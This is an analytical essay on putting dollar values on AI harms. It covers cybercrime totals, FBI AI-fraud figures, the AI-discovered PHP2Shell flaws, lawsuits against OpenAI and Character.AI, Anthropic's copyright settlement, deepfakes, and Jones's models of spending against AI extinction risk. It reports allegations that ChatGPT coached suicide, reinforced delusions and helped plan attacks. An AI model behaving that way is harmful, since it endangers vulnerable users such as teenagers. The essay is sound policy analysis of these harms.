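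The $500 billion leaves out lost sales, stolen trade secrets, harm to national security and victims' distress. It also leaves out the suffering of people whom gangs force to run online scams. UN estimates suggest there may be 120,000 of them in Myanmar and 100,000 in Cambodia. AI could reduce the number of captives by doing the work more cheaply, or increase it by making each captive more profitable.

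### Why totals in the trillions are doubtful

The research firm Cybersecurity Ventures predicted that cybercrime would cost the world $10.5 trillion in 2025 (Braue, 2025, *Cybercrime To Cost The World $12.2 Trillion Annually By 2031*). That is about a tenth of world GDP. An answer to the LessWrong question *Is cybercrime really costing trillions per year?* traces an earlier figure of $8 trillion to a report by Cybersecurity Ventures and the security company eSentire, which doesn't specify the costs behind the figure. Lukosiute and colleagues found no published method for a later eSentire estimate, and note that security vendors gain publicity from large damage figures.

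An estimate can be unrealistic even when its method is published. In 2018 the research organisation RAND published three models of how much was at risk, which gave $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. The two lower figures are what attackers could destroy or steal if they succeeded everywhere, with no allowance for how often they attack. The $10.1 trillion model treats every asset as vulnerable, including cornfields. The $22.5 trillion model applies the losses from about 900 incidents, all serious enough to enter a database, to whole industries. Because the models estimate what was at risk, their totals are weak evidence of actual losses.

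Crime reports are a more useful check. People reported $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024, most of them in the United States. If victims report 10% of losses, and losses in other countries are proportional to GDP, criminals took about $630 billion worldwide. If victims report 90%, the figure is $70 billion. People who lose a lot are probably more likely to report it, so the true figure is probably well below $630 billion.

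### Stolen money and used-up resources

About $275 billion of GovAI's $500 billion is money that criminals took, $125 billion is repair and $100 billion is prevention. The split is approximate, partly because the UK survey groups costs differently and GovAI counts fines and compensation as repair.

The stolen money is a transfer, while repair and prevention use up $225 billion of resources.

Criminals use up resources too. Suppose a gang spends $40 on staff and servers to steal $100. The gang gains $60, and the other $40 is a loss to society if the staff could have done equally valuable honest work. When crime is easy to enter, people keep joining until the newest criminals gain almost nothing. In the extreme case, criminals would use up resources worth the whole $275 billion. On GovAI's figures, cybercrime therefore uses up between $225 billion and $500 billion of resources a year.

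Anyone who gives no weight to thieves' gains should count the full $500 billion. Adding criminals' own costs to that total would count them twice. If a gang spends $40 to steal $100, for example, the $40 comes out of the $100 that the victim has already lost.

The choice of measure matters when AI makes crime cheaper. If AI cuts a gang's costs from $40 to $10 and the gang still steals $100, society is $30 better off by a calculation that counts the thieves' gains equally with everyone else's. Few people would accept that as a benefit of AI, so victims' losses seem the better measure. If the thieves live abroad, the stolen money is a loss to the victims' country under either measure.

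### What AI adds

As with a single breach, AI's contribution to the worldwide total depends on the counterfactual:

AI's contribution = losses with AI − losses without AI

AI's net effect on cybercrime losses can differ from the total losses in crimes where criminals used AI. Suppose scammers steal $10 million with AI-written messages, $3 million more than they would have stolen without AI, while banks use AI to block $4 million of other fraud. AI has reduced losses by $1 million overall, even though police could record $10 million of AI-related fraud.

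GovAI's example is a 20% rise in the cost of cybercrime, which would add $100 billion to a baseline of $500 billion. The researchers chose $100 billion because some AI companies have used losses on that scale to define catastrophic harm. They have no evidence that AI has raised costs by 20%.

| Baseline cost per year | Added by a 20% rise | Rise that would add $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $20 billion | 100% |
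| $500 billion | $100 billion | 20% |
| $1 trillion | $200 billion | 10% |

Lower thresholds need much smaller rises. California's AI safety law uses $1 billion, which is 0.2% of $500 billion.

### AI-related fraud in the FBI's figures

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) counted AI-related crime separately for the first time in its report on 2025. It received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, according to PPC Land's *AI linked fraud costs Americans 893 million FBI reports for 2025*. These made up 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses.

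The $893 million could be well above or below the losses that AI added. It includes money that scammers would have taken without AI. But many victims never report their losses, and others don't realise that a scammer used AI. The FBI acknowledges that its figures may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

The average loss was about $39,900 in complaints that mentioned AI and $20,300 in the rest. Investment scams probably explain part of the gap, since victims can lose their life savings to them with or without AI. These scams made up 71% of AI-related losses, or $632 million, but only 41% of all losses, based on IC3's total of $8.6 billion for investment scams. The averages therefore don't show that AI doubles what a scammer can take.

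Total reported losses rose by $4.3 billion from 2024 to 2025. Even if AI caused all of the $893 million in losses and there were no such losses in 2024, AI would explain only about a fifth of the increase. Its share could be larger if some victims didn't notice that AI was used against them.

If 4.3% of the $275 billion stolen worldwide also involved AI, AI-related theft would total about $12 billion a year. This is a rough estimate of recognised AI-related theft in 2025, before the release of the most capable hacking models of 2026. It doesn't measure how much of that theft AI caused.

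### Why a 20% rise would be hard to detect

If the cost of cybercrime rose from $500 billion to $600 billion, both figures would be well inside GovAI's interval. Repeating the same surveys every year would help detect such an increase, because errors that stayed the same would cancel out, but other errors would change from year to year. For example, if the share of losses that victims report rose from 10% to 12%, reported losses would rise by 20% without any additional crime.

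The UK survey has cost data from fewer than 80 large businesses, so its average can also depend on whether the sample happens to include one huge employer that had a bad year. The fall in the American survey's coverage from 30% to 14% suggests that the types of crime change quickly.

Reported American losses can rise by more than 20% in a year for many reasons, so even a perfectly measured rise of that size would not show that AI was responsible. Lukosiute and colleagues therefore recommend looking for more direct evidence, such as AI-written code in malware, discussion of AI tools on criminal forums and changes in the number of workers in scam operations. A standing panel of experts would then judge how much AI had added to losses.

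### Security spending as revenue and as a cost

Suppose a firm expects to lose $2 million a year to hackers. The hackers start using AI, which raises the expected loss to $5 million. The firm then pays an AI developer $1 million for a tool that brings the expected loss back to $2 million.

| | No AI | Hackers use AI | Hackers and firm use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $2 million | $5 million | $2 million |
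| Price of the tool | none | none | $1 million |
| Total cost to the firm | $2 million | $5 million | $3 million |

The tool saves the firm $2 million once hackers have AI, but the firm is still $1 million worse off than if AI did not exist. The developer correctly reports the $1 million as revenue, and a study like GovAI's would also be correct to count it as part of the cost of cybercrime. It would be a mistake to count the $2 million saving as a benefit of AI without subtracting the $3 million that AI added to the firm's expected loss.

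Some of the firm's $1 million is a transfer to the developer. If the tool costs $400,000 to supply, the developer gains $600,000, and the two together lose $400,000. A better tool that cut the expected loss to $500,000 would bring the firm's total cost to $1.5 million, less than it was before AI.

Some of Anthropic's sales may fit this pattern. Its restricted model Mythos can find, exploit and fix software flaws. In *Who Pays?*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Surnow calls Anthropic both the largest threat to cybersecurity and the main provider of the solution. Surnow reports that demand for Claude boomed after the release of Mythos and that shares in several security companies rose. But people buy Claude for many reasons, and nobody has measured how much of the new demand is for protection against AI.

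### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In audits using AI models, security researchers found two critical flaws in it, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let attackers run their own code on a server without logging in. PHP's developers released fixes on 21 October 2026, and some websites went into maintenance mode, according to reports collected in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026). The flaws set off mass patching worldwide, according to *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026). Banks in Japan went offline, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026).

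None of these reports gives a total cost. *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) reports that more than 22.6 million internet-exposed systems were potentially affected. If patching took an average of 15 minutes per system, at $100 an hour, the work would cost $565 million. The average time could be far lower because hosting companies can update many sites at once. Business lost while sites were offline would add to the cost.

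The benefit is the damage prevented. By 22 October, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials told reporters that none had worked. On 26 October there was still no widespread exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. A researcher had recorded 35 successful break-ins, all on decoy servers the researcher had set up to be easy to attack.

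Later reports describe a small number of real break-ins:

- On 29 October, Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, reported that the security company GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks. Another company, Dream, said that a suspected Chinese group had broken into servers affiliated with the US government.
- That group took full control of 25 servers, and AI helped it to build the attack, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026).
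- On 30 October, Arghire reported that attackers had taken over some Palo Alto Networks firewalls but no WordPress sites.
- In November, a related flaw reopened the same path for attackers, as Arghire (2026) explains in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, so the work of defending against it continued.

None of these reports describes mass exploitation. In December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether the industry had overreacted.

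The small number of break-ins doesn't show how many attacks the patches prevented. Germany's cybersecurity agency found the flaws harder to exploit than expected. Experts told Greig (*Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, 2026) that most of the published attack code worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. However, the head of the security company Trail of Bits said the company's own unpublished attack code worked on servers with ordinary settings. If so, a mass attack on unpatched sites may have been possible.

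A break-even calculation is more useful here than a guess at the damage avoided. Suppose the emergency cost $1 billion in total. WannaCry, a malware outbreak in 2017, cost $10 billion by high estimates, according to Lukosiute and colleagues. Assuming a mass attack through PHP would have cost the same, finding the flaws early was worthwhile if it reduced the chance of such an attack by at least 10 percentage points.

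Whether this counts as a benefit of AI depends on what it is compared with. For judging AI as a whole, the right comparison is a world without AI. Tsai quotes a rumour that the flaws go back to PHP 5, released in 2004. If people had missed them for two decades, they might have stayed hidden for many more years without AI, and the October emergency would be a harm caused by AI. For deciding whether to run an audit, the right comparison is a world in which attackers already have capable models, where it is far better for defenders to find the flaws first. Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the fix, so at least one attacker had already found the flaws or learned of them from a leak.

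Publishing a fix can also help attackers by revealing the flaw. In July 2026, the security company Searchlight Cyber published flaws in WordPress that it had found with an OpenAI model. Attackers then installed hidden access tools on vulnerable servers, according to Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell*. ELLIO's *wp2shell in the wild* reports that the flaws became public on 17 July and that another security company's decoy servers recorded a mass attack by midnight the next day. Updating made sites safer than before, but publication put sites that had not updated in much greater danger.

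### Who bears the losses

Surnow argues that the heaviest losses from AI-powered attacks may fall on small and foreign firms, because they have less access to the best defences. Only about 50 organisations could use Anthropic's Mythos model in its first two months, and when Anthropic expanded access to about 200, most were large multinationals. Small firms may also be unable to afford the computing and staff needed to use such a model. They also have less time to react than they used to, because the average gap between the disclosure of a flaw and its use in attacks fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026, by Surnow's figures.

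The largest losses in dollars will probably still fall on large organisations, which have more to steal. North Korean hackers stole $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025, and the casino company Caesars paid a $15 million ransom in 2023. Surnow's argument is more convincing when losses are measured against a firm's size. A $50,000 loss is a quarter of annual sales for a shop that sells $200,000 of goods a year, but it is negligible for a large bank.

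Small firms can benefit from AI audits without having access to the models. A shop whose website runs on PHP could get the October fix for free, but it still had to install the fix or use a hosting company that did. The WordPress attacks show how little time there can be to do this. Surnow suggests that AI companies or trusted third parties could scan small firms' systems for them, which would give the firms some of the protection that access to a model provides.

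Total losses could also fall while poorly protected victims lose more. If AI saved large companies $50 billion a year and cost small ones $30 billion, total losses would fall by $20 billion, but many more firms would be worse off. Lukosiute and colleagues warn that AI's net effect could be harmful in such a case even if defences improve overall.

Individuals gain much less than firms from software fixes. Fraud accounted for more than $17.7 billion of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, about 85% of the total, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Americans over 60 reported losing $7.7 billion to cybercrime, 37% more than the year before. Much of this fraud works by persuading people to hand over their money, which patching software does little to prevent.

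## Lawsuits over deaths and copyright as a measure of harm

Victims of fraud can usually say how much money they lost, but nobody can put a dollar value on a death, and it is difficult even for a copied book. Legal claims and settlements provide dollar amounts, many of them public, but these depend on the law, the evidence and what the defendant can afford, as well as on the harm.

### The injury suits against OpenAI

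On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT reinforces users' delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps people plan violent attacks, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states also accuse ChatGPT of coaching people to kill themselves, and that Arizona says the chatbot sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in their parents. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and the Canadian province of British Columbia did so in September. The company also faces dozens of private suits.

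These allegations have not been proven. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and that no system can be perfect. In August it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Fortune notes that all the incidents in the state suits may have happened before then, so they may be weak evidence about the current product. The states reply that the new version is not clearly safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media says some of its protections don't work as intended.

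Even if the states win, their lawsuits might not produce an estimate of the harm. They are suing under consumer protection laws, which usually set a penalty for each violation, such as a misleading statement about safety, so a state could win a large sum without proving that ChatGPT caused a single death. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and resolved claims by nearly every state. Meta agreed to that amount to end the litigation, so it can't be used to calculate how many teenagers were injured.

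The number of suits is no better as a measure of harm, because a state and a family can sue over the same death and other families never sue.

### Putting a value on a death

Analysts can use the value of a statistical life to convert deaths into dollars, but they first have to show that the product caused the deaths. Suppose 20 million teenagers use a chatbot, and 1 in 10,000 of them would die by suicide each year without it. About 2,000 users would then die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. If it raises the risk by 1%, it causes 20 more deaths, which cost $284 million at the Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million each. If it lowers the risk by 1%, because some users get help they would not have looked for elsewhere, it prevents 20 deaths and a loss of the same size. Chance alone typically changes a total of 2,000 deaths by about 45 from year to year,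 so no one could tell from the number of deaths whether the chatbot had raised or lowered the risk.

Courts look at one death at a time. Chat records may show that a chatbot encouraged a particular user, which is much stronger evidence than a statistic, but the court still has to judge what that user would have done otherwise. American civil cases usually require proof that the product more likely than not caused the harm. If there are 100 deaths, each with a 40% chance that the chatbot caused it, the chatbot probably caused about 40 of them, but none of the families wins. If the chance is 60%, all 100 families win, although the chatbot probably caused only about 60 of the deaths.

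In most US states, damages for a death mainly cover what the survivors lost, such as income and companionship. Few teenagers support a family, so the damages for a teenager's death can be far below the $14.2 million value of a statistical life.

Many people reject putting such a price on the death of a known person. The $14.2 million figure comes from choices about small risks, such as how much extra pay workers want for a slightly more dangerous job. Most parents would not accept any sum for their child's life, so no such price exists. Consent matters too, because the worker agrees to the risk and is paid for it, while a child who trusts a chatbot has not agreed to any risk.

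These objections are convincing when the victim is known. They are weaker when a regulator is deciding whether to require a $50 million safety measure that would prevent 20 deaths next year, because nobody yet knows who would die, and refusing to put a dollar value on the risk can amount to ignoring it. A reasonable compromise is to use the value of a statistical life when estimating the cost of risk across all users, and to report known deaths as a number of people. If the estimate already covers those deaths, adding them as a further cost would count them twice.

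### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI lets people talk to AI characters. Families have sued the company, claiming that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the service, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026.

The lawsuits were only part of the reason Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company blames high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". By calling the liabilities potential, the company admits none of the families' claims. It might have failed without any lawsuits, so investors' losses are a poor measure of the harm to users.

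Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that Character.AI had more than $50 million of debt and that Disney made an opening bid of $20 million. AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process* (2026) reports that the bid was for selected intellectual property, and that the company put its assets and its liabilities at $50 million to $100 million each. In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. At $14.2 million each, three deaths would come to $42.6 million. This shows how easily serious harm can exceed what a small company can pay, though it isn't an estimate of what Character.AI owes.

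Bankruptcy law also puts injured people behind some other creditors, usually lenders with a claim on particular assets and the lawyers who run the bankruptcy. Suppose a bankrupt company has $30 million and owes $10 million to these creditors, $50 million to suppliers, and $50 million to injured families, who rank equally with the suppliers. After the first $10 million is paid, the remaining $20 million covers 20 cents of each dollar owed to the suppliers and families, so the families receive $10 million. Measuring the harm by that payment would record only a fifth of the $50 million. Insurers or other defendants sometimes pay the families more. A buyer of the company's assets usually doesn't, because it can generally buy them free of the old company's debts.

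The limit on what a company can lose also weakens its reasons to be careful. If a company worth $30 million has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm, the expected harm is $10 million a year, but the company's expected loss is at most $300,000. Society would benefit from a precaution that removed the risk for $2 million a year, but the company's owners would lose money by paying for it.

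Some of the harm from a bankruptcy sale may never become a legal claim. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that state attorneys general told the court any sale of the company or its user data must address "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues". The price a buyer would pay for users' conversations depends on what the buyer can earn from them, so it does not measure how much users would mind a stranger reading them.

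### Anthropic's settlement with authors

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers is the largest known in a US copyright case. Three authors sued the company in 2024. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training AI on legally acquired books was fair use, which copyright law permits, but that downloading pirated copies was not. Anthropic had downloaded more than 7 million books from the pirate libraries LibGen and PiLiMi, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*.

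The judge let the authors sue as a group only over piracy, though news reports sometimes describe the settlement as payment for training. For example, Fortune (2026) says Anthropic will pay authors "after using pirated copies of their works to train its Claude chatbot". But Anthropic has stated that neither library was in the training data of any model it has released commercially, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement*. The settlement ends claims over the acquisition and copying of the listed books up to 25 August 2025. Authors can still sue over later conduct or over what Claude writes.

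A second judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, approved the settlement on 20 July 2026 and rejected arguments that it was too small, as The Korea Times' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reports. According to the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, the first payments of $2,203.56 per book, about 70% of the total, were expected to go out in the week of 23 November. Anthropic owes a final $450 million plus interest, due within 30 days of its stock market listing, or by about 20 December. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Bartz Class Counsels says payouts on or before Nov. 15* (2026) calculates that this will bring the total to a little over $3,000 per book. Authors with a publisher typically get half.

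Most of this money is a transfer from Anthropic's owners to authors and publishers, but the work of lawyers on both sides and the time authors spent on claims use up resources. The court cut the plaintiffs' lawyers' fees to about $101.56 million, or 6.8% of the settlement, and two firms that it left out are appealing, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*.

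The size of the settlement reflects American copyright law more than any estimate of the authors' losses. In most countries, damages depend on the actual harm or the infringer's profit. US law instead lets courts award statutory damages, an amount per work within a fixed range. The table applies different amounts per book to the 482,460 eligible books, including $30, an assumed price for a legal copy.

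| Basis | Per book | All eligible books |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a legal copy | $30 | $14 million |
| Minimum statutory damages | $750 | $362 million |
| Settlement, before fees | $3,109 | $1.5 billion |
| Maximum for ordinary infringement | $30,000 | $14.5 billion |
| Maximum for wilful infringement | $150,000 | $72.4 billion |

The law allowed damages of anywhere from $362 million to $72.4 billion for the same conduct and harm. The maximum was almost 16 times Anthropic's 2025 revenue. Even a 2% chance of paying it would be an expected cost of about $1.4 billion, so Anthropic had good reason to settle even if the authors had lost little.

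A payment far above the harm can still be a sensible deterrent. If copyright owners caught only one in 100 companies that pirated a $30 book, each company caught would have to pay $3,000 for piracy to cost as much, on average, as buying the book. As a measure of the loss from the copy, though, $3,000 would be 100 times too high.

Courts can also disagree about similar conduct. In a case against Meta, which had also downloaded books from LibGen, the court treated the copies as part of training and found the training to be fair use, according to Wolters Kluwer. The difference between that result and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement reflects how two courts read the law, so it doesn't show that Meta's downloads did less harm.

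### What copying books costs society

Copying a book that already exists takes nothing away from its readers. If Anthropic would otherwise have bought a new copy, the author and publisher lost a sale, but Anthropic kept the money it would have spent. If it would have bought a second-hand copy, they lost nothing.

The larger possible harm is that people write less. Suppose AI reduces authors' incomes so much that 1,000 books go unwritten. Each would have been worth $100,000 to readers and taken $60,000 worth of the author's time, which the author now spends on other work. Society loses $40,000 per book, or $40 million in all. If authors still write the same books but buyers pay less for them, the authors' loss is a transfer to the buyers.

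AI could also increase the supply of good books by helping people to write them. The settlement isn't evidence of whether AI will increase or reduce that supply, because a drop in new writing would come mostly from competition with AI-written text, and the settlement leaves claims about Claude's output open. It would be a mistake to subtract the $1.5 billion from the benefits of AI as the cost of lost writing, or to assume that the payment has made up for any future loss.

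### How far payments can be from the harm

Payments can fall far short of the harm because many victims never sue or cannot prove their case, and those who win may not be paid in full. Suppose a product injures 1,000 people and each loses $100,000, for a total of $100 million. Half of them realise that the product was responsible, a tenth of those sue, and half of those who sue can prove their case. The 25 winners are owed $2.5 million, but the company is bankrupt and pays only 20% of that, which is $500,000, or 0.5% of the harm.

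Authors and publishers in the Anthropic case claimed 91.3% of the eligible books, compared with a typical rate of around 10% in class actions, according to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. If a company pays a fixed sum per claim, a 10% claim rate cuts its bill by 90% without reducing the harm.

Only about 7% of the 7 million books that Anthropic downloaded were eligible for payment. To qualify, a book needed a standard identification number and timely registration with the US Copyright Office. Some authors missed out because their publishers had failed to register their books, and the publisher Macmillan has offered to make up the lost payments. Owners of ineligible books can still sue, but without timely registration they can't claim statutory damages and would have to prove what they lost. Some of the 7 million may be duplicates or out of copyright, so the number of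 owners left out is uncertain.

Payments can also exceed the harm. Statutory damages are sometimes set high to deter others, and courts add punitive damages to punish especially bad conduct. Companies also settle weak claims to avoid legal fees. A company that would spend $200,000 to defeat a baseless claim may pay $50,000 to end it, although it has harmed nobody. The amounts claimants ask for are even less reliable, since they are the opening position in a negotiation.

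These errors do not cancel out predictably, so no single multiplier can turn legal payments into an estimate of harm. A payment is a good estimate only if it reimburses a proven loss, such as a hospital bill, and covers everyone affected. In other cases, the evidence disclosed in a lawsuit can be more useful than the amount paid. For example, internal records may show how many users a company knew to be at risk, which would help researchers estimate harm among people who never sued.

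### Harms without a market price

Some harms are hard to put in dollars even when the victim and the cause are known. One example is sexual deepfakes, which are fake images or videos that show a real person naked or in a sexual act without their consent. A victim may pay for therapy, miss work or hire someone to get the images removed, and those costs belong in a money total. But the humiliation and the fear of who has seen the images have no market price to add to that total.

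Measuring harm by what victims would pay to prevent it (willingness to pay) understates harm to poorer people, since a teenager with $200 can't offer more than $200 to prevent a deepfake. Asking how much money they would accept to put up with the harm (willingness to accept) avoids that limit, but many people would refuse any amount, and the average would then depend on the cap the researcher chose.

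Such harms are better reported in their own units next to the money total. For deepfakes, these could include the number of victims, how many were children, how long the images stayed online and how many victims changed schools or jobs. Each figure needs a year and a source, as a dollar figure does, and an estimate of how many cases went unreported.

A break-even value can help readers weigh a gain in dollars against a number of victims. Suppose an image generator brings its users and its maker a net gain of $50 million a year, and people use it to make sexual deepfakes of 10,000 victims a year. The gain exceeds the harm only if the harm averages less than $5,000 per victim.

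Some will object that other people's enjoyment can never justify such abuse, whatever the totals. For them, the cost of prevention is a more useful figure. A filter might cost $1 million a year, including the value of the harmless images it wrongly blocks, and prevent 9,000 of the 10,000 cases. That would be about $111 per victim protected. People who disagree about how to value the harm could still agree that the filter is worth buying.

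## How much it is worth spending to avoid an AI catastrophe

Analysts can roughly estimate the losses from breaches, fraud and injuries because these leave records. No such records exist for an AI disaster that kills millions of people, or everyone, because none has happened, and nobody would survive an extinction to record it. A few years without a disaster are weak evidence that one won't happen, and even a long safe record would cover weaker AI than the models still to come. Smaller incidents, such as the Hugging Face breach, can change an estimate of the risk but aren't enough to produce one.

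Economists therefore start with a judgment about the probability and ask what people would pay to reduce it.

### The value of avoiding a 1% risk of death

The best-known calculation is by Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from a value of a statistical life of $10 million, which is typical of US agencies. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth

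$10 million × 1% = $100,000 per person

US output is about $85,000 per person a year, so $100,000 per person is more than a year's GDP. That sum reflects the value of all a person's remaining years, so a country could spread the payment. Over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 per person a year, or about 6% of output.

That is the most it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk. A programme that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth a tenth as much.

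Jones compares spending to avoid an AI catastrophe with the response to the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. The comparison makes large sums seem less strange, but Jones accepts that 4% may not have been the right amount.

### Jones's 2025 model

In the full model, a country spends a share *s* of its output on safety each year for *T* years, and then faces a single risk of extinction:

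risk = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^(*sT*)]

Here δ₀ is the risk without spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and ξ is the fraction of that share that one year's output would remove. Jones's main case sets δ₀ at 1%, φ and ξ at one half, and *T* at ten years. Spending a total of one year's output would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Spending a second year's output would cut it to 0.625%, but no amount of spending would cut it below 0.5%.

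A typical 40-year-old has 40 years left to live, but only 30 when the risk arrives ten years later, so Jones reduces the value of life to $7.5 million and then discounts it by 1% a year. The result is about 120 times a year's consumption per person. The country should keep raising its spending until the safety gained from another dollar is worth only as much to people as the consumption they give up for it.

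Jones estimates that it is worth spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would cut the risk to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, the average was 8.1% of GDP, although in a third of them it was worth spending nothing because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. Jones concludes that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, which Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, puts at more than $310 billion a year.

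### Ten years of spending, one year of cost

These shares appear too high for the model's inputs. Spending 15.8% of output a year for ten years costs 1.58 years of output. That spending lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about 0.4 years of output (0.33% × 120), so the cost is nearly four times the benefit. Jones calculates that removing all of the removable risk is worth only 0.6 years of output, so a country should pay at most 6% of output a year for ten years to remove it.

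The cause seems to be that the model counts the safety bought by ten years of spending but subtracts only one year of lost consumption. The last column of the table subtracts the cost in every year and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

| Case | Jones's share of GDP per year | With every year's cost counted |
|---|---|---|
| Main case, 1% risk | 15.8% | 0% |
| 0.5% risk | 8.3% | 0% |
| 2% risk | 23.2% | 0% |
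| Money can remove a fifth of the risk, not half | 5.9% | 0% |
| A year's output eliminates 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2% | 0% |
| A year's output eliminates 80% of it | 12.5% | 0% |
| 1% risk, with some weight on future generations | 29.5% | 2.7% |
| 5% risk | not reported | 8.3% |
| 10% risk | not reported | 15.8% |

In the main case, the first dollar of spending buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile when the ten-year risk of catastrophe reaches about 2.4%. Most of Jones's simulations assume a risk of at most 2%, so the best amount would probably be zero in those too.

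The case for large spending therefore depends on a higher risk, more effective measures or concern for future people. Many AI researchers estimate a higher risk. In a survey of more than 2,500 of them that Jones cites, the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, though the survey did not ask specifically about the next ten years. Jones counts only as many future people as are alive today and values each of their lives at twice the remaining life of a current adult. That triples what is at stake, so a 1% risk is enough to justify some spending.

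Other economists and philosophers also favour spending more. *The Economics of p(doom)*, which summarises a separate model by Growiec and Prettner, finds that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies very large spending, and that in some cases people would prefer not to develop the technology. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes in general, even without counting the interests of future generations.

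### Fast growth against a yearly risk of extinction

The 2025 model assumes that AI is coming and asks what to spend on safety. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, had asked whether to use the technology at all. In that model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, far more than current evidence on productivity supports, but each year of use carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones calls the risk figures "completely made up". It is worth continuing as long as

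yearly risk of extinction × value of a year of life < growth rate

Jones values a year of life at about $250,000, or six times the average American's annual consumption of $40,000. Multiplying a 1% risk by six gives 6%, which is below the 10% threshold, so people should use the AI. A 2% risk gives 12%, so they should shut it down immediately.

As people grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption. At a 1% risk they should stop when it reaches ten times consumption. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra income loses value:

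- If every doubling of income improves life by the same amount (logarithmic utility), people should continue for 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, and the chance of extinction along the way would be one in three.
- If each doubling improves life by half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%.

In the second case, even unlimited income would make a year of life only a sixth better than it is today. Few people would accept a large risk of death for that. Poorer people have more to gain from extra income, so they might reasonably accept more risk than rich people. *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?* (Gilson, 2024) quotes Jones's worry that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

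### Why longer lives change the answer

Extra income matters less as people get richer, but an extra year of life is worth about as much as any other year. Suppose AI could double a person's remaining life from 40 years to 80, with every year equally good. Someone who cared equally about all those years would accept up to a 50% chance of immediate death for the longer life.

Jones adds this possibility in a second model, in which AI brings a single risk of extinction at the start. The table shows the largest risk worth taking. Without AI, consumption in the model grows by 2% a year and life expectancy is 100 years.

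| Value of each further doubling of income | 10% growth | 10% growth, life expectancy of 200 | Unlimited income | Unlimited income, life expectancy of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly constant | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Half the previous one | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| A quarter of the previous one | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Unless each doubling of income is worth as much as the one before, longer lives matter much more than faster growth. However, fast growth does not guarantee that AI will double life expectancy, so anyone who accepts a 25% risk of catastrophe for the sake of longer lives is relying on a medical forecast.

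Putting more weight on the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk. In the middle row, it lowers the acceptable risk for unlimited income from 7.1% to 3.1%, because more is at stake. If AI also lengthens lives, it raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. The 91% comes from an extreme assumption by Jones, a discount rate so low that halving the death rate makes the future about eleven times as valuable, partly because the population keeps growing faster.

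Society also has more options than using AI or rejecting it. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* adds pausing to work on safety and growing without advanced AI. Both weaken the case for accepting a high risk, because people could become richer without taking it.

### Invented probabilities

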